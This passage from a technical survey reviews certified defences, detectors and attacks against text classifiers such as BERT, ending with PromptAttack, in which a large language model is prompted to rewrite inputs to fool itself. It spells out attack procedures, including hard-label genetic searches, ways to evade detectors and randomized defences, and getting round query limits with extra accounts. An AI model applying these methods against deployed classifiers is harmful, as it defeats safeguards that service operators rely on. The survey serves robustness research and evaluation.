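for a vector (a, b). At the centre of the box, the scores are 1.3 and −0.3. The half-widths are 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. "Positive" therefore scores at least 0.8 and "negative" at most 0.0, which certifies the label.

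Even here, the bound of 0.8 for "positive" is lower than the score of any real word, because it comes from the corner (0.6, 0.4), where there is no word. The lowest score among the three real words is 1.0, from "decent". If the box were twice as wide, the worst scores would both be 0.3 and the proof would fail.

A box around every word also allows all the words to change at once. Huang and colleagues wanted to certify against at most δ changes, so they used a tighter shape for the first layer. They took the vector of every text with a single substitution and moved it δ times as far from the original. With δ = 3, the average of three of these points, each for a different word, is exactly the vector of the text with all three substitutions, so the shape spanned by the points contains every permitted text.

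### Training a network that can be certified

Ordinary networks are almost impossible to certify in this way because their ranges become too wide. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to minimise a weighted sum of the usual loss and the highest loss that the ranges allow. They started with tiny boxes and gradually enlarged them to full size. The table compares this method with ordinary training, and with training that adds four randomly altered copies of each text. The SNLI model adds up word vectors regardless of order.

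| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network, ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, same network, altered copies | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, same network, trained on bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, word-sum model, ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, same model, altered copies | – | 68.5% | 7.7% |
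| SNLI, same model, trained on bounds | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the IMDB network trained on bounds, the proof and the attack place accuracy under the permitted substitutions between 74.2% and 75.0%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. Training on bounds was two to four times slower per pass through the data.

The results also depend on the word vectors. Jia and colleagues added a layer that rearranges the vectors so that synonyms fit into smaller boxes. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they switched from GloVe to counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms closer together.

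Their exhaustive search showed a smaller benefit for synonym swaps. On the film-review sentences, training on bounds gave 76.5% accuracy against every permitted combination, only about two percentage points more than training against HotFlip, and clean accuracy fell from 84.8% to 81.7%. The advantage was much larger for typos, at 73.1% compared with 25.8%. Training on bounds seems to help most when the attacker has very many options.

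### Why the bounds fail for BERT

The 2019 experiments used networks much smaller than BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no result for interval bounds on BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and become useless.

The ranges grow because interval arithmetic does not track how numbers are related. If a number lies between −1 and 1, subtracting it from itself always gives 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and returns a range from −2 to 2. Each layer passes such errors to the next, which adds its own. If each layer tripled the width of the ranges, 12 layers would multiply it by more than 500,000.

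Attention, the step in which BERT mixes information between positions, makes this worse. It multiplies uncertain numbers by other uncertain numbers and uses a softmax to set each position's weight. Suppose two positions could each have any score from 0 to 2. The highest possible weight for either is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. The method must allow for both positions having a weight of 0.88 at once, even though the weights always add up to 1.

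BERT's tokenization is another obstacle. The method draws a box around whole-word vectors, but BERT may split a synonym into more pieces than the original word, which shifts the position of every token after it.

### SAFER: a vote over random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many random variations of a text and returns the most common label. The method needs no access to the model's internals. The paper proves a bound on how much an attacker can change the share of variations that receive each label.

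SAFER gives each word a replacement set, usually of up to 100 similar words including the word itself. It creates each random copy of a text by replacing every word with one drawn from its set, where each word in the set is equally likely. If the attacker replaces a word with a synonym, SAFER draws from the synonym's set instead. But if the two sets share 95 of their 100 words, 95% of the draws could have come from either set.

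Let q_i be the smallest such overlap between the set for word i and the set for any permitted synonym. If the attacker changes R words, the share of votes for any label can move by at most

Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

using the R words with the smallest overlaps. The attacker could take Q from the correct label and give it to the runner-up, so a certificate requires the correct label to lead by more than 2Q. With overlaps of 0.95, two changes give Q = 0.0975 and require a lead of 0.195. Ten changes require a lead of 0.80, and with 14 no lead is large enough.

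Yet Ye and colleagues certify long reviews in which every word may change. This is possible because they build the replacement sets by following chains of synonyms. In a small cluster of linked words, every word has the same set, so the overlap is 1 and swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. Only in clusters larger than the maximum set size, K, do the sets differ. Raising K increases the overlap but scrambles the text more, as their results for a convolutional network on IMDB show:

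| Maximum set size K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises SAFER for linking unrelated words in this way and reports a case in which its clean accuracy had to fall from 96% to 82%.

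Computing the exact vote share would require running the model on every possible copy, so SAFER estimates it from 5,000 random copies and allows for sampling error. With two labels, this allowance adds about 0.046 to the required lead and keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a text below 1%.

SAFER needs only the model's answers, so it works with BERT, for which it certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. In the same experiments, undefended BERT was only 20.1% accurate under TextFooler's attack. On Amazon reviews, which have five labels, SAFER certified just 24.9% with a convolutional network, but that was more than the 14.0% certified by the method of Jia and colleagues.

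Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews, but Ye and colleagues measured 79.7% for the same method with a different synonym list.

### RanMASK: a vote over random maskings

SAFER's proof assumes that the attacker uses the defender's synonym list. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents RanMASK, which needs no list. RanMASK makes many copies of a text, hides a random selection of words in each, classifies the copies, and takes a vote. BERT suits this method because it learned in pretraining to handle hidden words, and the developer also fine-tunes it on masked texts.

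Suppose a text has n words, the attacker has changed d of them, and each masked copy keeps k words and hides the rest. If a masked copy of the original and one of the altered text hide the same positions, and those positions include every changed word, the two copies are identical and must receive the same label.

There are C(n, k) ways to choose which k words to keep, and C(n − d, k) of them avoid all the changed words. So the kept words miss every change with probability

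C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

Let Δ be 1 minus this probability. Only this share of the copies can be affected. Let p be the share of copies of the original text that receive the correct label. In the worst case, every affected copy had voted correctly and now votes for a wrong label, which leaves a vote share of p − Δ. The correct label is certain to win if more than half of the votes remain:

p > 0.5 + Δ

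For a 40-word text with four words kept, roughly an AG News item with 90% masking, two changes give

C(38, 4) / C(40, 4) = (36 × 35) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.808

so Δ is 0.192 and the vote share must exceed 0.692.

Zeng and colleagues use a tighter bound. An affected copy that already had the wrong label cannot take a vote away from the correct label, so they multiply Δ by β, the share of affected copies that had the correct label. Their estimates of β for randomly chosen word positions on AG News were almost equal to p, so they used p instead of β. The condition becomes p(1 − Δ) > 0.5. The table compares the vote shares that the two bounds require for the 40-word text.

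| Words changed | Copies that miss every change | Simple bound | Bound with β ≈ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | above 0.600 | above 0.556 |
| 2 | 80.8% | above 0.692 | above 0.619 |
| 5 | 57.3% | above 0.927 | above 0.873 |
| 6 | 50.7% | above 0.993 | above 0.985 |
| 7 | 44.8% | impossible | impossible |

Seven changes are out of reach for both, because even a unanimous vote could fall to 44.8%.

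The tighter bound can fail because an attacker does not choose positions at random. Suppose 65% of the copies vote correctly, including every copy that contains either of two important words. Then β is 1 for those words, and changing both could reduce the vote share to 0.65 − 0.192 = 0.458, although the approximation would have certified the text against two changes. Only the simple bound gives a guarantee against the worst case.

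According to Zeng and colleagues, RanMASK certifies more than half of AG News texts against any change to five words, and more than half of the short film reviews in SST-2 against any change to two. These figures may be one word too high. As printed, their procedure raises the number of changed words until the certification test fails, then returns the number that failed. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's results on AG News, including a median of one certified change when only 40% of the words are masked. The proof cannot support that result, because each word stays visible in 60% of the masked copies, so changing one word could reduce even a unanimous vote to 40%. If the same error affects the result for 90% masking, the median there is four words instead of five.

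### The cost of masking

Certifying a text with RanMASK takes 1,000 calls to the model to find the winning label and another 5,000 to estimate its vote share, with 95% confidence. An ordinary classification takes one call. Tests of the defence against actual attacks used only 100 copies per text.

Heavy masking also removes information. *MaskPure* lists RanMASK's accuracy on AG News as 96.2% with 40% masking and 91.1% with 90%. The topic of a news item is often clear from a few words, but the sentiment of a film review may depend on a single word. *CERT-ED* (2024) found that RanMASK's accuracy on IMDB fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when it masked 95% of the words.

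Lighter masking removes most of the protection. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), RanMASK with 30% masking had 93.5% clean accuracy on AG News, but 22.5% to 42.9% accuracy under three attacks.

*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) restores some of the lost information by having Alpaca, a large language model, guess the hidden words before classification. Its certificates needed masking rates of up to 90%, but a rate of only 5% worked best against actual attacks in preliminary tests. At 5%, each word stays visible in 95% of the copies, so the masking bound guarantees nothing.

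### Reordering, insertion and deletion

RanMASK compares two texts position by position. If an attacker inserts one word at the beginning, every later word moves, and the comparison may count nearly the whole text as changed. *CERT-ED* instead deletes random words and certifies against edit distance, which counts each insertion, deletion or substitution as one change. It had better clean accuracy and stronger certificates than RanMASK on four of five datasets. On the fifth, AG News, RanMASK was ahead when more than 90% of the words were hidden or deleted. Unlike deletion, masking keeps the positions of the missing words, which helps more in a short text.

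Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended certificates to four kinds of change, with a different kind of random noise for each:

- for substitution, the defence draws random synonyms, favouring the closest;
- for reordering, it shuffles words within random groups;
- for insertion, it adds random numbers to the word vectors and shuffles the whole text;
- for deletion, it randomly replaces word vectors with zeros.

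In each case, the certificate gives a radius, the total amount of change the vote can tolerate. The formula for reordering is the simplest:

radius = λ(p_A − p_B)

Here λ is the size of the shuffled groups, p_A is the vote share of the winning label and p_B is that of the runner-up. The total change is the sum of the distances the words move. With groups of ten and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 8. Swapping two neighbouring words moves each by one place, which adds 2 to the total, so the certificate covers three such swaps at separate places. A fourth brings the total to the limit of 8.

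For substitution, the radius measures how far down a word's list of synonyms each replacement is, so changing a word to its closest synonym uses less of the radius than changing it to its tenth closest. Zhang and colleagues argue that giving every synonym equal probability, as SAFER does, is unrealistic and lowers SAFER's certified accuracy.

Insertion is harder because the new word can be anything. Text-CRS represents it as two changes, one to the order of the words and one to the vectors at the end of the text, where there may be only padding. It handles the first by shuffling the words and the second by adding random numbers to the vectors. But the classifier then has to work without word order, which could matter a lot in a sentence such as "not bad, but good".

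Zhang and colleagues tested the method with an LSTM and BERT on AG News, Amazon and IMDB. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across five attacks, 64% better than earlier methods. The earlier methods they list for large models were designed only for substitution, so part of this lead may come from the other kinds of attack.

*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results, where an attacker alters a document to move it up the list.

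### S-GBT: limiting how fast the output can change

*S-GBT* (June 2026) returns to small networks that the defender can analyse directly. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, called GBM, limits how fast the model's output can change as its input changes. S-GBT also limits how fast that rate itself can change. For an input that moves by δ_j in each direction j, the output moves by at most

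Σ_j M_j|δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_jk|δ_j||δ_k|

where M_j is the highest possible rate of change and T_jk is the highest possible change in that rate. Training then penalises large values of M and T.

The researchers say that this gives tighter certificates, but the formula does not support this claim. If M_j is the highest rate anywhere in the permitted region, the first sum alone limits the change in the output, so adding a second sum that is never negative can only loosen the bound. The penalty on T may still make the trained model smoother.

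They tested convolutional networks and LSTMs that read in both directions, on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions with ten topics.

| Dataset and model | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | 79.4% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 88.4% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Yahoo, convolutional network | 63.3% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
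| Yahoo, LSTM | 66.4% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.8% |

The 90.7% is the accuracy under one attack. The paper calls it "certified robust accuracy", but no proof covers the texts it counts. The figure can exceed the clean accuracy because it leaves out texts that the model got wrong before any attack. As a share of all texts, it is about 0.907 × 63.3%, or 57%.

This makes the comparison with GBM uncertain. GBM scored 67.3% in the same test, and the paper claims an improvement of 23.4 percentage points. But S-GBT is the only method in the comparison whose accuracy under attack ever exceeds its clean accuracy. If the figures for the other methods are shares of all texts, GBM did better than S-GBT in this test.

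### What the certificates leave out

The biggest gap in certificates based on synonym lists is that they don't cover substitutions outside the list. In the vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 of the 50,000 words have no listed neighbour, so their certificates hold only if an attacker never replaces those words, and BERT-Attack would try to replace any of them. SAFER certified 87% of IMDB reviews with its own list, but kept only 39.5% accuracy under TextFooler in the 2021 benchmark, where the attacker used a different list. The benchmark used a separately trained version of SAFER, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the certificates clearly did not hold for the new list.

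RanMASK's certificates cover any replacement word, including misspellings, but only if few words are changed. For the median text, RanMASK certifies up to five changes. BERT-Attack and TextFooler both changed more words than that in an average AG News item when attacking undefended BERT. A paraphrase can replace most of the words and change their order, so none of the certificates described here cover it, except perhaps when the rewording is very light.

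Certificates can also cover changes that should alter the answer. In the journal version of their paper, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) define an adversarial example as one that keeps its correct label, but their proof does not use this condition. A certificate against any two changes to "a good film with a great cast" also covers "a bad film with a terrible cast". The classifier must then give both texts the same label, so it is wrong about one of them. This is less of a problem for news topics, which rarely depend on two words. That may be one reason RanMASK certifies more changes on AG News than on film reviews.

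A defender also has to weigh the protection against mistakes on ordinary texts. If all mistakes matter equally, the IMDB network that Jia and colleagues trained on bounds makes fewer mistakes overall than their ordinary network only when more than about 11% of incoming reviews come from an attacker using the genetic attack.

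## From 2019: detection, randomness and attackers who adapt

Robust training and certificates often reduce a classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts. Another approach is to leave the classifier as it is and check each incoming text for signs of tampering. The defence can then reject a suspicious text or repair it before the classifier labels it.

### Restoring the altered words

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DISP, a defence that puts two extra BERT models in front of the classifier. The first model, trained on texts that the researchers had altered with typos and word swaps, marks each token as altered or unaltered. DISP replaces each token marked as altered with a blank, and the second model predicts a word vector for the blank from the two tokens on each side. DISP then inserts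 the word with the nearest vector. This need not be the original word, as long as the classifier gives the right label. In one review, DISP replaced a misspelling of "original" with "imaginative".

To test DISP, the researchers made 50 random alterations of each text and kept one that fooled BERT, if any did. When the alterations swapped words for near neighbours, BERT's accuracy was 65.6% on short film reviews (SST-2) and 86.2% on IMDB. DISP raised these figures to 77.8% and 93.5%.

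DISP was much worse at finding the altered words. For the same kind of swap on IMDB, it found only 21% of them, and about 80% of the words it marked were unaltered. If a text has been altered just enough to change its label, replacing almost any of its words may change the label back, which would explain why accuracy recovered anyway. Repairs can also do harm. In one misspelled review, DISP changed "funny" to "silly", and the classifier wrongly labelled the review negative.

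The alterations in these tests targeted BERT alone. Zhou and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

### Replacing rare words with common ones

Like TextFooler, other word-substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that a typical word replaced by PWWS in IMDB reviews occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, while a typical substitute occurred about 80 times. Their detector, FGWS, reverses the process:

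1. It finds the words in the text that are rarer than a set threshold.
2. It replaces each with the most common of its WordNet synonyms and near neighbours in GloVe, if that word is more common than the one in the text.
3. It queries the classifier with both versions and flags the text if the probability of the first predicted label falls by more than a second threshold.

For example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labelled negative with 56.3% probability. FGWS happened to restore both original words, and the probability of "negative" fell to about 0.1%, a drop large enough to flag the text.

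The researchers set the second threshold so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. On IMDB, it caught 76.4% of the reviews altered by PWWS and 81.5% of those altered by Alzantot's genetic attack, with false alarms on 9.3% of unaltered reviews. DISP caught 66.2% and 70.4%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Both detectors did worse on SST-2, where FGWS caught 65.6% and 57.0%, with 11.4% false alarms.

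A false-alarm rate of about 10% is high for a service that receives few attacks. If 100 of every 10,000 reviews are altered, FGWS would catch about 76 of them and wrongly flag about 920 others. Rejecting every flagged text would therefore be a poor policy, and classifying the repaired version does less damage. When Mozes and colleagues applied the replacements to unaltered texts, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

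They also tried attacks that could only use substitutes as common as the original words. These attacks were much less successful because they had fewer substitutes to choose from, which suggests that attacks designed to evade FGWS succeed less often. But this was a preliminary test, and the attacks did not search for texts that would fool both the classifier and the detector.

### Random rewriting of suspicious texts

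*Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) introduced ADFAR, a defence that combines detection with random substitution. ADFAR retrains the classifier and gives it a second output that predicts whether a text has been altered. If a text is flagged, ADFAR replaces 30% of its words, starting with the rare ones and choosing the rest at random. For each of these words, it finds the 20 nearest synonyms in counter-fitted embeddings, keeps the ten most common and picks one at random as the replacement. The classifier then labels the new version.

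On MR, the detector caught 84.0% of altered texts, and 90.1% of the texts it flagged had been altered. If the test used equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, the detector also flagged about 9% of the unaltered ones. The table compares ADFAR with two other defences against TextFooler.

| Defence for BERT | MR, clean | MR, attacked | IMDB, attacked | MNLI, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 16.9% | 12.4% | 11.3% |
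| DISP | 82.0% | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.1% |
| SAFER | 79.0% | 55.4% | 88.1% | 54.7% |
| ADFAR | 86.6% | 66.0% | 89.2% | 67.8% |

The random rewriting accounts for most of ADFAR's protection. Rewriting every text instead of only the suspicious ones raised accuracy under attack on MR to 72.8%, but lowered clean accuracy to 85.0%. The detector therefore keeps accuracy higher on unaltered texts but misses some altered ones.

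Bao and colleagues say the randomness is meant to confuse the attack's search. TextFooler compares the scores from successive queries, and if the defence rewrites the text differently each time, some of the differences in score are due to chance. An attacker could repeat each query and average the scores, but the researchers did not test this.

### A model that already knows how to spot replacements

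RTD-Guard, which Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, presented in March 2026, needs no altered texts for training. It uses ELECTRA, a relative of BERT with a different pretraining exercise. A masked language model replaces some of the words in a text, and ELECTRA learns to tell which ones. This is close to what a detector of word-substitution attacks has to do, so the researchers used the public model unchanged:

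1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard hides the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the classifier with the original and the masked text.
4. It squares the change in the probability of the first predicted label and flags the text if the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

In one news item, TextFooler-style substitutions changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier changed its label from Science and Technology to World, with a probability of 54%. After RTD-Guard hid tokens including "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", the classifier gave the correct label again, with a probability of 96%.

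The table shows the share of altered texts that FGWS and RTD-Guard caught in the same experiment, with false alarms fixed at 10%.

| Attack on BERT | AG News, FGWS | AG News, RTD-Guard | IMDB, FGWS | IMDB, RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.4% | 97.5% | 84.6% | 98.5% |
| PWWS | 91.0% | 98.1% | 88.2% | 98.1% |
| BAE | 65.0% | 98.1% | 62.1% | 98.0% |
| TFAdjusted | 64.1% | 100% | 72.6% | 96.3% |

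FGWS was poor at detecting BAE attacks, probably because BAE's masked language model often proposes common words. RTD-Guard detected nearly all the adversarial texts, including those from TFAdjusted, whose strict rules are meant to preserve meaning and grammar. RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds to process 2,444 news items, about four times as long as the classifier alone, while a detector that queries the classifier once per word took 384.1 seconds.

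These attacks all targeted an undefended BERT. They stop as soon as the label changes, which often leaves the wrong label only narrowly ahead, like the 54% above, and makes the original label easy to restore. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could keep changing words until the wrong label had a larger lead, or change more words than the detector hides. The attacker could also download ELECTRA and discard any substitute that ELECTRA marks as suspicious. Zhu and colleagues tested none of these strategies, so the detection rates apply only to attackers who do not know that the detector exists.

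### How votes hide the score

A defence can also look strong because it withholds information from the attack. SAFER can combine the results for its random copies of a text by averaging logits or counting votes. In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues compared these options on AG News and found that the choice greatly affected accuracy under TextFooler. They ran the same comparison on RanMASK.

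| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under attack, averaged logits | Under attack, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | – |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Suppose a substitution lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.80 in each of 100 copies. If TextFooler uses the average probability as its score, the score falls by 0.15, so it keeps the substitution and looks for another. But all 100 copies still vote for the correct label, so the score stays at 100% if TextFooler uses the vote share instead. The attack then finds no substitute that lowers the score, so it leaves the word unchanged, even if one more substitution would have changed most of the votes.

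Light masking makes this problem worse for the attacker because the copies are almost identical and nearly always agree. With 90% of the words hidden, the copies disagree more often, so the vote share probably reveals smaller changes. This would explain why voting helped the 90% version least.

Li and colleagues believe that voting makes a system harder to attack in practice. But they knew of no effective attack on voting systems, so a voting system may score highly only because the attack was unsuitable. They therefore recommend that researchers average the logits when testing a new defence.

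### Attacks that need only the label

Hiding the scores is an obvious precaution, and *TextDecepter* (2020), which describes an early hard-label attack, notes that a service can do it easily. TextFooler needs scores to rank words and compare candidates, but hard-label attacks work without them by starting from a heavily altered text and working back towards the original.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* presents one such attack, which later researchers call HLGA. The attack replaces up to 30% of the words at random, restores as many as it can, and then runs a genetic search with a population of 30 texts and up to 100 generations. Because the attack has no access to the model's scores, the search looks for the text most similar to the original among those the model still misclassifies. Each mutation tries to restore one original word and, if that fails,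 tests the word's other synonyms.

HLGA cut BERT's accuracy to 1.1% on IMDB and 5.8% on AG News, compared with 13.6% and 12.5% for TextFooler on the same texts. It also changed fewer words, 3.1% instead of 6.1% on IMDB. Scores may still be useful to an attacker, because HLGA has no minimum similarity, whereas TextFooler rejects candidates below its similarity threshold. HLGA can also need many queries. The paper gives no counts, but a single mutation can require 51, so one generation could need about 1,500.

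Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, set a limit of 1,000 queries per text. Their attack starts with random synonyms too, but works out afresh which original word to restore after each restoration. It then improves the words that are still different:

1. It tests five random synonyms of the original word on the classifier and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong.
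2. It takes five synonyms of that word and measures how each would change the similarity of the whole text. This needs no queries, because the attacker can run the sentence encoder privately.
3. It combines the results into a direction in the space of word vectors that should increase similarity.
4. It looks for a synonym of the original word in that direction that keeps the label wrong.

On AG News, with the same query limit, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words with an average similarity of 0.74, while HLGA changed 17.8% with an average similarity of 0.61. Both attacks reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.8% because they use the same random first stage, which determines whether the label changes.

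Getting a wrong label without scores is therefore easy, but keeping the text close to the original is harder. Against a convolutional network, the first stage alone changed 31% of the words in IMDB reviews and left a similarity of only 0.35, while the full attack changed 3.3% and left a similarity of 0.93. Short texts remain a problem. The average similarity for BERT on MR was 0.74, below the 0.84 that the 2021 benchmark requires, so many of these texts would not count as successes there. Ten volunteers still gave 87.4% of the altered MR sentences their original label.

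### Extreme confidence

A classifier can hide useful information even when it returns probabilities. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, divided a classifier's logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

p(label k) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A small temperature T pushes the top label's probability close to 1, and a large T makes the labels almost equally probable. Neither changes which label has the highest logit, so each text keeps its label at any temperature and the same adversarial examples exist.

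Suppose a substitution reduces the correct label's lead over a single rival from 2 to 1.5. At T = 1, the label's probability falls from 88% to 82%, which any score-based attack can detect. At T = 0.05, the leads become 40 and 30, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds both probabilities to exactly 1. The attack then cannot distinguish a helpful substitution from a useless one.

The researchers tested this on MR with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The table gives accuracy under three attacks.

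| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | 20.4% | 31.4% |
| Same model, underconfident | 21.0% | 25.2% | 31.2% |
| Same model, overconfident | 54.4% | 59.3% | 37.7% |
| PGD training | 19.9% | 26.7% | 33.7% |
| PGD training with rescaled gradients | 58.0% | 64.5% | 39.9% |

Overconfidence tripled the accuracy under TextFooler, although the model had not improved at all. Underconfidence had a much smaller effect.

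The last row shows that this can happen by accident. DDi-AT, a published adversarial training method, had seemed robust, with 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler. Raina and colleagues found that it made the model overconfident, and traced this to a step that rescales the gradients during training. Adding the same step to PGD nearly tripled its apparent robustness to TextFooler, and adding it to ordinary training raised accuracy under the attack from 17.8% to 47.2%.

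An attacker who has the logits can choose a more moderate temperature before starting the search. The researchers report that even a basic adjustment removed most of the apparent robustness, and a search for the best temperature removed nearly all of it. They recommend this check for every test of a defence. If a service returns only rounded probabilities, the attacker may not be able to recover the lost detail, but a hard-label attack does not need it.

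### Who chooses last

These cases have a common cause. A developer usually tests a new defence with attacks that existed before it, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and then choose an attack. Let A(d, a) be the accuracy of defence d under attack a. A test with an existing attack a₀ gives A(d, a₀), but the attacker can pick the attack with the lowest result:

min_a A(d, a) ≤ A(d, a₀)

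The published figure is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy that the defence would keep against the best attack under the same rules. An invented example with two defences and two attacks shows why the order matters:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 80% | 30% |
| Defence 2 | 30% | 80% |

If the defender has to choose first, the attacker picks whichever attack reduces accuracy to 30%, but the defender can keep 80% if the attacker has to choose first. A developer who designs a defence against TextFooler and then tests it with TextFooler is choosing after the attacker, while a company that deploys the defence has to choose before the attacker does.

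The same issue arose earlier with image classifiers. As Raina and colleagues recount, Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that some defences only obscured the gradients that attacks relied on, so the attacks failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. It arose again with large language models in 2025, when attacks tailored to particular defences defeated many that had looked strong in earlier tests.

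An attacker who chooses last has an advantage but may still fail. A defence could in principle do well against every attack, and a valid certificate holds for every attack within its stated set of changes, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

### Secret, changing and rate-limited defences

The argument assumes that the attacker can learn enough about the defence to exploit it. In the example above, a defender who secretly tosses a coin to choose between the two defences would keep an average of 55% against either attack, instead of 30%. Secrecy therefore helps, at least until the attacker can find out which defence is running.

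An attacker with no access to the target model has to build texts on another model and hope that they transfer to the target. In the HLGA experiments, BERT correctly classified 84.6% of the IMDB reviews that had been altered to fool a convolutional network, and 80.8% of those altered to fool an LSTM. Transfer was easier on SNLI, where BERT's accuracy fell to 54.9% in one test. But an attacker who can test many texts on the target does much better, as GBDA did against BERT with texts built on GPT-2, so keeping a defence secret helps little against such an attacker.

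Some defences change from one query to the next. *SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) replaces a classifier's last layer with several small ones that rely on different features of the text, and combines their outputs with partly random weights. An attack that compares two scores is therefore comparing the outputs of two slightly different models. Across 14 attacks, SHIELD raised accuracy by 15% to 70% in relative terms, with almost no loss on ordinary texts.

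An attacker can average out this kind of noise by repeating each query. Averaging n queries divides the variation by √n, so if the score varies by about 0.05 between identical queries and the attacker needs a precision of 0.01, each measurement takes about 25 queries. At that rate, TextFooler would need about 28,000 queries for an average IMDB review instead of 1,134.

A hard-label attack can avoid much of this difficulty. With 1,000 queries per text, Liu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a SHIELD-protected BERT on AG News to under 13%. That is higher than the 2.8% for an undefended BERT, but still far from safe. Their result may slightly overstate the danger, because a text that fools a randomized classifier once can fail when the attacker sends it again.

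The remaining option is to limit the number of queries. Li and colleagues thought that almost no model could withstand an unlimited number. With lower limits, HQA-Attack changed more words and produced texts less similar to the originals, but it could still work on real services. Liu and colleagues used it on sentiment services from Google and Alibaba with at most 350 queries per text, and it changed about 7% of the words for Google's and about 6% for Alibaba's. They did not report how often it succeeded.

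Query limits work best alongside a defence that makes each attack use more queries. In the 2021 benchmark, TextFooler used an average of 488 queries per IMDB review against plain BERT and 1,702 against SAFER with averaged logits. A limit of 1,000 queries would therefore cut short the typical attack on SAFER but not on plain BERT. However, an attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts.

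## 2023 to 2026: larger language models and larger computing budgets

Most of the attacks described so far alter a text one word at a time and often need hundreds of queries. Large language models gave attackers another option because they can reword a whole sentence in fluent English, changing several words together. Many of these models have billions of parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, so researchers have also tested whether larger models are harder to fool.

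### Asking a model to fool itself

In *An LLM can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) had the target model write the alterations. The prompt in their attack, PromptAttack, contains a text, its correct label, and a request for a new version that keeps the meaning but "should be classified as" something else. It also includes one of nine instructions, such as replacing up to two words with synonyms, changing up to two letters, paraphrasing the sentence, or ending it with a meaningless handle like "@fasuv3". The attack tries all nine instructions and, if several versions fool the model, keeps the one closest to the original by BERTScore.

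A filter rejects any version with a BERTScore below about 0.93, and any word-level or letter-level edit that changes more than 15% of the words. The table gives average success rates over six test sets. The first column is for Adversarial GLUE, whose texts researchers selected in 2021 because they fooled BERT and similar models.

| Target | Adversarial GLUE | PromptAttack, filtered | PromptAttack, unfiltered |
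|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 37.6% | 50.8% | 71.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 40.8% | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.5% | 42.5% | 59.9% |

Adding five examples of the requested edit raised the filtered rate for GPT-3.5 to 48.3%. It lowered the rate for the smaller Llama 2 to 40.1%, because Llama 2 copied the format of the examples and produced texts that the filter rejected. The quality of the model writing the texts evidently matters, since texts that GPT-3.5 had written to fool itself also fooled the smaller Llama 2 64.9% of the time, more often than Llama 2's own texts did.

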